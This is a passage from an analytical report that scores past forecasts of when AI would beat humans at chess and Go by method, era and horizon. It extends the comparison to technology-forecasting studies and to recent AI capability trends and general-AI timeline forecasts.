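| Forum, 7 dan | Poll | Go | 2012 | 1 to 2 | −2.0 to −1.0 | Batch of 27 |
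| Coulom | Judgement | Go | 2014 | 10 | +2.4 | Single |
| Bostrom | Curve | Go | 2014 | 10 | +2.6 | Single |
| Bowling | Judgement | Go | 2015 | 5 | Kept (+2.1) | Single |
| Forum, 9 dan | Poll | Go | 2015 | 10 | +3.8 | Batch of 21 |
| AI researchers | Poll | Poker | 2016 | 3 | 0.0 | Batch |
| AI researchers | Poll | StarCraft | 2016 | 5 | +0.6 to +1.2, or about −1 | Batch |
| Metaculus crowd | Market | StarCraft | 2017–18 | 1.1 to 2.6 | +0.3 to +1.0 | Batch |

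### Sorting the errors

The next table sorts 25 forecasts for chess and Go in four ways. It leaves out the five limits that held, the two lists, and the three rows for poker and StarCraft. The size of an error is the same whether the forecast was early or late, and the error of a failed limit is measured from its bound. The forum's 6-dan poll was not clearly early or late, so wherever it is included, the early and late columns add up to one less than the total.

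| Group | Forecasts | Too early | Too late | Median size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Rating curve | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Judgement | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Poll | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Bet | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Made by 1980 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Made 1981–1999 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Made 2000–2015 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Chess | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Go | 11 | 3 | 7 | 1.5 |
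| Horizon up to 5 years | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Horizon over 5 and up to 10 years | 9 | 4 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Horizon over 10 years | 9 | 1 | 8 | 0.9 |

Bets appear to be the most accurate method because of how they are scored. Each bet here is scored as a date limit that the loser got wrong, so its recorded error is the smallest one consistent with losing the bet. Whether the error is too optimistic or too pessimistic also depends on who lost. McCarthy's side expected too much of programs, and Edwards's first opponent expected too little.

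Among the methods that name a date, rating curves have the smallest median error, but that median comes from only three forecasts. Levy and Yamashita were each wrong by a factor of less than 1.4. Bostrom was wrong by a factor of six, a slightly larger error than that of Coulom's guess in the same year.

Four of the six forecasts made by 1980 were too early, and five of the eight made since 2000 were too late. This fits the common view that early forecasts came too soon and later ones too late. But all six of the early forecasts are about chess and all eight of the late ones are about Go, so the effect of era can't be separated from the effect of game in these two periods. Only the middle period has forecasts for both games. Four of its chess forecasts were too early and four too late, while one of its Go forecasts was too early and two were too late.

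Among forecasts that clearly predicted too early or too late a date, 8 of 14 for chess were too early, compared with 3 of 10 for Go. If the early and late errors were distributed randomly among these forecasts, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 18% of the time. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference between the games, because it treats the forecasts as independent, and many of them aren't.

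### What the horizon explains

How far ahead a forecast looked is a far better guide than anything else to whether its date was too early or too late. None of the forecasts of five years or less predicted too late a date, and only one of the nine forecasts of more than ten years predicted too early a date.

Much of this is arithmetic. When two forecasts are made at the same time for the same event, the longer one always has the higher timing error. Sorting forecasts by horizon therefore tends to sort them by the sign of their error too, and it doesn't explain why the forecasters disagreed.

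A fairer test is whether people gave longer forecasts when the event was further off. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the 25 forecast waits and the actual waits is about 0.4, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Without the forum's 6-dan poll, it drops below 0.3. Six of the forecasts were for ten years, and the actual waits for those six ranged from less than nine months to 39.5 years.

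The size of the errors barely changes with horizon, with a median of about 1.0 in all three groups. Long-range forecasts missed by more years, but not by a larger factor. Horizon therefore explains the direction of the errors better than method does, largely by construction, but it does not explain their size better.

The same forecast can have very different errors depending on the date it is scored from. Levy's forecast of 2035 for Go has an error of +0.9 scored from 1994 and +4.1 scored from January 2015, when he still held to it.

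### The same game in the same years

Differences in error between forecasts for the same game and period are more likely to come from the method. This table groups the errors by game and period, leaving out Levy's forecast of 2035.

| Method | Chess, 1968–1986 | Chess, 1988–1990 | Go, 2008–2012 | Go, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | −1.9; one kept | +2.1 | None |
| Rating curve | −0.4 | None | −0.2 | +2.6 |
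| Judgement | +0.7, +0.9; one kept | +3.8, −0.9 | +0.4; one kept | +2.4; one kept |
| Poll | −1.8 | +0.5 | About 0, about −1.5 | +3.8 |
| Bet | −1.1, −1.0, +0.3 | −0.3 | None | None |

The cleanest comparison is Hearn's in August 2008, because the forecaster, the gap and the date are all held constant. His hardware calculation allowed 32 years for programs to gain eight handicap stones. At the rate of one stone a year that Grace later estimated, programs would gain eight stones by August 2016, an error of +0.1. Nobody published that extrapolation in 2008, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast, but it shows that the choice of rate alone can account for nearly all of Hearn's error.

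By 2014 the choice of method made much less difference. Coulom judged from his own programs, Bostrom extended a trend, and the forum voted, and all three forecast about ten years. Bostrom's trend had the same slope as Grace's, so his ten-year forecast implies a gap of about ten grades. Zen's KGS rank of 5 dan in 2012 suggested a gap less than half as wide. Bostrom's error therefore came from where he put the start and end of the trend line, which the method leaves to the forecaster.

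The experts did not all agree on Coulom's ten years. Brundage says that he and others had called that answer too pessimistic before AlphaGo appeared. Bowling's "maximum of five years" was correct, but the real wait was less than a quarter of that.

In chess, the forecasts made between May 1989 and October 1990 give the best comparison of methods. The Deep Thought team hoped for 1992, Adams gave a limit of early 1994, Edwards bet on the end of 1995, Kurzweil said by the end of the decade, and the median of the Edmonton survey was 2000. The correct year, 1997, falls within that range. But the survey's named respondents gave years from 1994 to 2014, and one said "never", so people using the same method disagreed more than the methods did.

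Kasparov gave no date. In a 1989 interview translated in Chess History's *Chess and Computers*, he called the idea of a computer world champion "Ridiculous!" He later conceded to Hsu and colleagues that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

Four forecasters used two methods each, which removes differences in knowledge between people:

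| Forecaster | Formal method | Error | Informal answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, chess | Rating line, 1986 | −0.4 | Survey answer, 1989 | +1.7 |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chess | Hardware, with colleagues, 1990 | −1.9 | Survey answer, 1989 | −0.7 |
| Hearn, Go | Hardware, 2008 | +2.1 | Feeling, 2008 | +0.4 |
| Brundage, 2017 | Atari trends | Brier 0.12 | General impressions | Brier 0.25 |

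The formal method was more accurate in the two cases where it extended past performance and less accurate in the two where it started from computing speed. Four people are too few to settle anything, and Feng-hsiung Hsu's article was partly an announcement of a machine he was building, but these cases are better evidence for a difference between methods than the medians are.

### Counting only full batches

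Most of the single forecasts are in the table because someone quoted them later. Excluding them would remove every hardware forecast, rating curve and private bet, leaving no forecasts to compare for three of the five methods.

The difference between the games also disappears. Both full batches of chess answers were too late, at +0.5 and +1.9. Of the three Go batches, one was about right, one was too early and one was far too late. The impression that chess forecasters were over-optimistic rests on Simon and Newell, the bets against Levy and a poll that Thompson recalled thirty years later.

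The specialists' lists have the best record of any batch of forecasts. According to Tsan-sheng Hsu, they cover 16 games for 2000 and 15 for 2010. The outcome is clear for ten of the 2000 forecasts and six of the 2010 forecasts. Programs had reached the expected level in time in 12 of these 16 cases, and the forecast was too early in the other four. However, the specialists only had to predict the level programs would reach by a given year, not the year they would reach it.

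The 2016 survey of researchers covered many tasks besides games. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counts six milestones that the researchers expected too early and six that they expected too late, so their errors showed no overall bias in either direction. Only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% limits.

Forecasters also report their own records selectively. In his HuffPost UK article, Levy calls most of his predictions "spot on". He lists the two bets he won and a correct forecast that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. He admits the mistake about 2035, but leaves out his 1973 remark that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction and his 1989 answer of 2014. He also recalls an article that named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat the reigning champion. According to the newsgroup thread, his 1986 projection was given as 1994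 in the book he wrote with Newborn in 1991. These forecasts may come from different articles, but if they come from the same one, he has misremembered a forecast with an error of −0.4 as exactly right.

People can also remember expert forecasts as worse than they were. Almost three years after the Lee match, the blogger den Hengst recalled that most experts had thought a win at Go was a couple of decades away. But the forecasts recorded in 2014 and 2015 were mostly for ten years or less, and Levy's is the only one here for twenty.

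### Moving the dates

Eight of the Go forecasts concern the best human players, and their errors depend on which AlphaGo match counts.

| Forecast | October 2015 | March 2016 | May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, from 1994 | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Hut, 1997 | +2.5 | +2.4 | +2.3 |
| Hearn's calculation, 2008 | +2.2 | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| Hearn's feeling, 2008 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Yamashita, 2011 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
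| Coulom, 2014 | +2.8 | +2.4 | +1.7 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | +3.0 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Forum, 2015 | +5.1 | +3.8 | +2.4 |

Changing the date does not change whether any forecast is too early or too late, and seven of the eight are too late on all three dates. The three Go limits that held also hold on every date. The most accurate forecast is Yamashita's curve with 2015 or 2016, but Hearn's feeling with 2017. The forum's error falls by more than half when the date moves from 2015 to 2017, while Hut's hardly changes.

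A forecast made by extrapolating chess ratings can also be measured against the year when computer ratings passed human ones. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts that year at 2006, when the Swedish list rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. Measured against 2006, Levy's extrapolation to 1994 has an error of −1.3. The 2006 date is uncertain, because the lead was only 51 points and another list once cut the ratings of its leading programs by around 200 points at once.

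The choice of year for each computer win matters most for the claim that fitted curves did best. If computers won at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016, the median error of the three curves is 0.4. If they won in 2006 and 2017, it is 1.3, which is no better than judgement.

### The case for each explanation

The evidence that errors follow the method comes from people who used two methods and from Hearn's eight stones. Extending past performance was more accurate than the same person's judgement in both pairs, and extending computing speed was less accurate in both. This makes sense because only a performance trend includes improvements in programming. The evidence is limited, though, because forecasters could fit curves only where ratings existed, and mostly did so while progress was steady. Nobody fitted a curve to poker or StarCraft, where it might have failed badly. The combined table covers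 five methods and five games (chess, checkers, Go, poker and StarCraft), but has no forecast for 11 of the 25 combinations, eight of them in checkers and poker.

The best evidence that errors follow the era comes from the earliest and latest forecasts. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* finds some support for the impression that the first published predictions, beginning with Simon's talk in 1957, were widely over-optimistic. In 2014 and 2015, every Go forecast that named a date overestimated the wait by a factor of five or more, regardless of method. But Levy in 1973 and Thompson in about 1980 were too cautious about chess, in a decade when their colleagues were betting on the programs.

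The 2014 forecasts may have been too late more because the event was so close. Something similar happened in chess. In 1993 Hyatt moved his date from 2000 to the 2010s, and the newsgroup's median was 2008. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that predictions before the 1997 match decidedly favoured Kasparov because he had dominated the end of the 1996 match. Forecasts made only months before a win also have very little room to be too early, so some of this lateness would occur even if forecasters had no bias.

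The forecasters' errors were also related, and the 35 rows contain well under 35 independent forecasts. Levy, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Hearn account for seven of the rows, and Levy was the opponent in two more. The newsgroup's members could see the results of the Edmonton survey when they answered, and Hearn included his own two figures in the message containing his poll.

The game alone doesn't explain the errors. Chess programs improved at a fairly steady rate in public, while Go programs stalled, jumped in 2006 when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, and jumped again with neural networks. Forecasters can't date such jumps, which could explain why Go forecasts were late. But almost all the late Go forecasts were about beating the best players. Cook's bet that a program would beat Tromp, a strong amateur, was nearly right. The forum's poll on 6 dan was about right, and its poll on 7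 dan was too early.

That suggests that the errors are due more to AlphaGo than to Go itself. None of the five methods accounted for how much effort a developer would put in, even though Brundage reports that game-AI experts who met about a year before the Lee match generally agreed that a concerted push by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Zen still needed two or three handicap stones against professionals in the summer of 2016. If no large company had taken an interest and Zen had kept gaining a stone a year, programs would have caught up in about 2019. The error would then be +1.1 for Coulom's expert guess and −0.9 for Yamashita's fitted curve, so the two would have done about equally well.

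## How the same methods have scored on other technology and on recent AI

The game record has only 25 scored forecasts for chess and Go that missed or named a date, and a handful of people made many of them. Researchers have graded hundreds of forecasts about other technologies, and some of the researchers sorted their results by method. These samples can show whether trend lines also beat experts outside games, although the researchers disagree about what counts as a correct forecast.

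### Trend lines against expert opinion

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared technology forecasts on nine attributes in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Expert methods produced the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

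*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the success rates from that work were 38% to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. A forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted wait. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 had to come true between 2004 and 2016, which is a timing error between −0.4 and +0.5 in this report's terms.

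Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, enlarged the sample in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the enlarged sample had 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess, and the analysts checked 1,055 of them. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). It took forecasts about population, the economy, energy and technology from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The analysts could establish what had happened for 435 of the 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess.

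| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Average miss, if the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10 years |

The table leaves out two categories with fewer than ten forecasts each. Quantitative trends succeeded three times as often as expert opinion, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 times if the two were equally good. Quantitative trends also succeeded more often than models, but that gap was small enough to be chance.

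The comparison between trends and experts is less reliable than the odds suggest, because 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from one report, which Gordon and Helmer wrote for the RAND research organization in 1964. Some of its forecasts were hard to grade, such as the one that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. The quantitative forecasts came from only three documents, whose success rates ran from 20% to 68%. Mullins's result may therefore depend as much on which documents the analysts read as on the forecasting methods. It is also hard to separate the method from the people who used it in forecasts about games.

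The experts in Mullins's sample also predicted dates that were about six years too late on average. But that average covers only the 19 events that had happened. It leaves out events the experts expected that never happened, so they may have been less pessimistic than it suggests.

Mullins concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. Trend lines clearly did, with 38 successes where guessing would have produced about 16. The evidence suggests that experts did not, since they had 10 successes where guessing would have produced about 12. The statistical test could only have shown that a method was clearly worse than guessing, and Mullins treated the lack of such proof as evidence that the method was better. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, also found its model of a random guess unconvincing. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate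 do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, he adds that very few studies allow confident conclusions about which factors made forecasts accurate.

Forecasts in this sample succeeded between 33% and 36% of the time for horizons of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years. The game forecasts also had a similar median error at every horizon, about one step. Fye and colleagues, however, found a 14% success rate for long horizons, and nothing in the two samples explains the difference.

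The 30% rule can also be applied to the game forecasts. If we leave out the bets, which set deadlines, 4 of the 20 remaining chess and Go forecasts succeed: Yamashita's curve, Hearn's feeling, the Edmonton survey and the forum's poll on 6 dan. Levy's rating line from 1986 just fails, because the wait was 36% longer than the eight years he projected. Treating the five limits that held as predicted dates would raise the count to 7 of 25. Individual judgement then succeeds in 2 of 12 cases (17%), almost the same as the expert rate in Mullins's sample. Rating curves succeed in 1 of 3, too few for a comparison.

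### A deadline is easier to meet than a date

Kott and Perconti's own results look far better. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five publications dated 1991 to 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with four to ten of them scoring each one, and the average was 0.76.

A forecast earned full marks if the technology existed in any developed country by 2020, whether as a product on sale, a system in experimental use, or a prototype that had passed its qualifying tests. Forecasts of weapons that appeared in 2001 and in 2019 scored the same. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' hedges, treating "it is possible, if research succeeds" as a flat claim that the technology would exist.

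By that rule, Piet Hut's remark that computers might need a hundred years to win at Go would be entirely correct if it meant "by 2097", even though its timing error is +2.4. The rule suits Kott and Perconti's question of whether an army planning its research could rely on such forecasts, but a high score is little evidence that a forecaster can name the right year. The rule also ignores technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, as Kott and Perconti acknowledge.

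In their results, forecasts about sensing, communications, computing and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) found a similar split among 100 innovations listed in a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Fewer than half had arrived by 2000, but about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright suspected that these fields were easier to forecast because their cost and capability were already following steady trends in 1967. Chess ratings also follow a steady trend. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the same book and judged 12 of them, or 38%, correct.

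Accuracy scores depend on the grader, most clearly for Ray Kurzweil, whose 1990 forecast for chess came true. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy on a list of 147 predictions. Dan Luu, who writes about computing and has graded a number of well-known futurists, checked the same list and got 7%. Luu traced Kurzweil's failures to his assumption that exponential growth would continue in almost every field, including fields where it was already slowing. Growth in computing power was a sound basis for forecasting chess in 1990, but in 2001 Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to life expectancy, predicting that within a decade it would be rising by more than a year every year.

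Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and every one had a poor record. For contrast, Luu added people remembered as good forecasters, which biases the selection. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50%, which Luu credits to his detailed knowledge of the industry. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against rash ones. Levy won his first two chess bets in much the same way.

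### METR's line and the models that came after it

Since 2025, the AI forecasts most like a chess rating curve have come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each task. It then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

The calculation resembles the one behind Elo ratings. If p is the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, METR's original method assumes that

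log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α measures the strength of the model and β how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which both sides equal zero, or t = 2^(α/β). In the Elo formula, the same expression for the odds rises in a straight line with the gap between two players. Here the task takes the place of the opponent, and the logarithm of its length takes the place of the opponent's rating.

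In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported that the length of software tasks that leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, models would complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2030, with 80% confidence. If the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued, they might do so by early 2027. It is too early to score either forecast.

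Later models allow an interim check. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about one hour in February 2025. METR's chart *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, at about 12 hours. Those 3.6 doublings would take 25 months at the seven-month pace, so the longer trend has a timing error of +1.1. The faster pace, which reaches a one-month horizon by early 2027, implies a doubling every three to four months and has an error between 0 and +0.3.

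Choosing which years to fit therefore mattered more than choosing to fit a line. The same was true in Go, but there the recent years gave worse forecasts, because the slowdown in KGS ranks after 2012 did not last, while the 2024 speed-up in AI models did. A forecaster looking at either chart at the time could not have known whether the change would last.

Part of METR's miss comes from a change in the scale when it replaced its set of tasks in January 2026. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven systems with horizons on both versions and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. On the new scale, a seven-month doubling time would become 5.8 months, and the error would fall from +1.1 to +0.9. Seven systems is a small sample, but changes to the rating lists caused the same problem in chess.

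Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal steps on METR's scale mean equal progress. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks, using the data to determine how difficulty rises with length. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, and beyond that it rises roughly as METR assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models covered the easier range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rise in those years required little improvement in ability. In chess, by contrast, a 200-point lead means the same expected score whatever the players' ratings. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

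METR found that an exponential fitted its results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but neither alternative levels off, so the comparison didn't test whether progress might be nearing a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) uses METR's results for 15 leading models to propose that it may be. The time horizons METR measures have kept rising since then. Several Go programmers had a similar doubt around 2011, when they expected Monte Carlo tree search to reach a limit, though the ratings showed no sign of one.

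METR's chart may soon be unable to show whether its trend still holds. METR put Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the chart, at 16 hours or more in May 2026, and calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which fits METR's trend to earlier models and checks it against later ones, follows METR in leaving out anything above that length. The rule is sensible, but it excludes the models needed to test the trend.

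### An index without a champion

The research group Epoch AI avoids METR's ceiling by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical method again resembles Elo, but the score is harder to interpret because it is not expressed in human working time.

The index has risen steadily. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, estimated that the best models had gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. At 15 points a year, that 17-point gain would have taken 14 months. It took 13, an error of about +0.1. This tests Epoch AI's published slope mostly on later data, but Epoch AI had not forecast a date.

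*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) extends a similar scale further. Leading models were gaining about 0.55 of its capability units a year. At that rate they would gain 1.65 units by October 2028 and reach a horizon of 17 weeks on METR's measure, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. If these are working weeks, the central estimate is about four times as long as the month-long tasks projected from METR's seven-month trend for some time between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The paper calls its forecast naive, and it can't be scored until October 2028.

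These trends resemble the one in chess in that a measured quantity is rising at a fairly constant rate. But a chess forecaster could use the champion's public rating as the end point. Nobody has placed the best human on Epoch AI's index, and a month of work on METR's scale is a round number, so neither trend can be used to predict when AI will overtake people in general.

### What panels and a scenario expected

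In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts predicted, among other things, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the AI experts' was 2030. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, about three years after the forecasts, so the errors were +2.1 for the superforecasters and +1.4 for the AI experts.

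The institute graded these forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The experts had given a gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%, so their Brier scores were 0.84 and 0.95. Both groups had also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks. These four questions cover one field in one period, and a single burst of progress could have caused all four errors. Still, the errors look like those of the 2014 and 2015 Go forecasts, which all gave dates that were too late even though the event was close.

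Experts have kept making this mistake. The institute now surveys a standing panel, and in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research…* (2026) it judged from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, erred in the other direction. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI development over the following years in detail and gave figures for benchmark scores, company revenue and other quantities. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group's own assessment, found that these quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025. If that pace applied throughout, each predicted level arrived after about one and a half times the expected wait, an error of −0.6.

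That is a smaller miss than the panel's, though the forecasters scored their own forecasts and were looking only a few months ahead. Scenarios also combine several of the methods scored here, because their writers extend trends where they have them and use judgement elsewhere. This scenario's forecasts for 2027 and later can't be scored yet.

### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of general AI, roughly a system that can do whatever people can, go back as far as forecasts for chess. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. It classed 62 as coming from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other non-experts. Of the experts, 34% named a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

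Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not visibly improved predictions of when AI would arrive. Their evidence shows that experts and non-experts gave similar answers, but not that they were equally wrong, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Go experts showed the same tendency to place an event a fixed number of years away, and kept saying that a computer win was ten years off. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

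They attributed the poor performance to the task. Experts forecast well when they learn quickly whether they were right, and nobody forecasting general AI had received such feedback. Chess and Go programmers got it every year at tournaments, yet their forecasts of when programs would beat the champions were hardly better.

AI Impacts, whose 2016 survey included the game tasks, has asked researchers several times when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date in the 2023 survey was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those two surveys.

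In the same 2023 survey, researchers gave 2116 as the date when all human occupations would be fully automatable. The two questions are close in meaning, but the answers are 69 years apart. Part of the gap must come from wording, as it did when AI Impacts asked some people for years and others for probabilities. Chess forecasts had one such ambiguity, whether the computer had to win a game or a match, but general AI has no agreed end point.

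To give its forecasts a clear end point, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panelists would agree that general AI exists, under a definition that requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median 80% chance that this happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

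The crowd on Metaculus expects it much sooner. In July 2026 its median date was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, which has to pass an easier set of tests. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines* (Todd, 2025), the crowd thought general AI was about 50 years away in 2020, but by December 2024 its median was 2031. Over the next 19 months the median moved later by about as much time as had passed, so the expected wait stayed near six years. The dates alone don't show whether the crowd is reacting sensibly to slower progress than it had expected or repeating the Go experts' habit of giving the same wait each time.

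| Forecast | Method | Status in October 2026 | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, seven-month doubling | Curve | Month-long tasks open until 2030 | +1.1 at 12 hours |
| METR, faster recent pace | Curve | Month-long tasks open until early 2027 | 0 to +0.3 at 12 hours |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 17-week horizon | Curve | Open until October 2028 | None yet |
| Tournament experts, mathematics gold medal | Poll | Known | +1.4 |
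| Tournament superforecasters, mathematics gold medal | Poll | Known | +2.1 |
| AI Futures Project, figures for 2025 | Scenario | Known for 2025, otherwise open | −0.6 |
| AI Impacts, machines better at every task by 2047 | Poll | Open | None yet |
| Metaculus, general AI by October 2032 | Crowd | Open | None yet |

METR's early date for when AI will complete month-long tasks will be the first of these forecasts to come due, within a few months. To check it, METR or someone else will need tasks about ten times longer than the current set can reliably measure, and people willing to spend a month on each to provide a human time for comparison.
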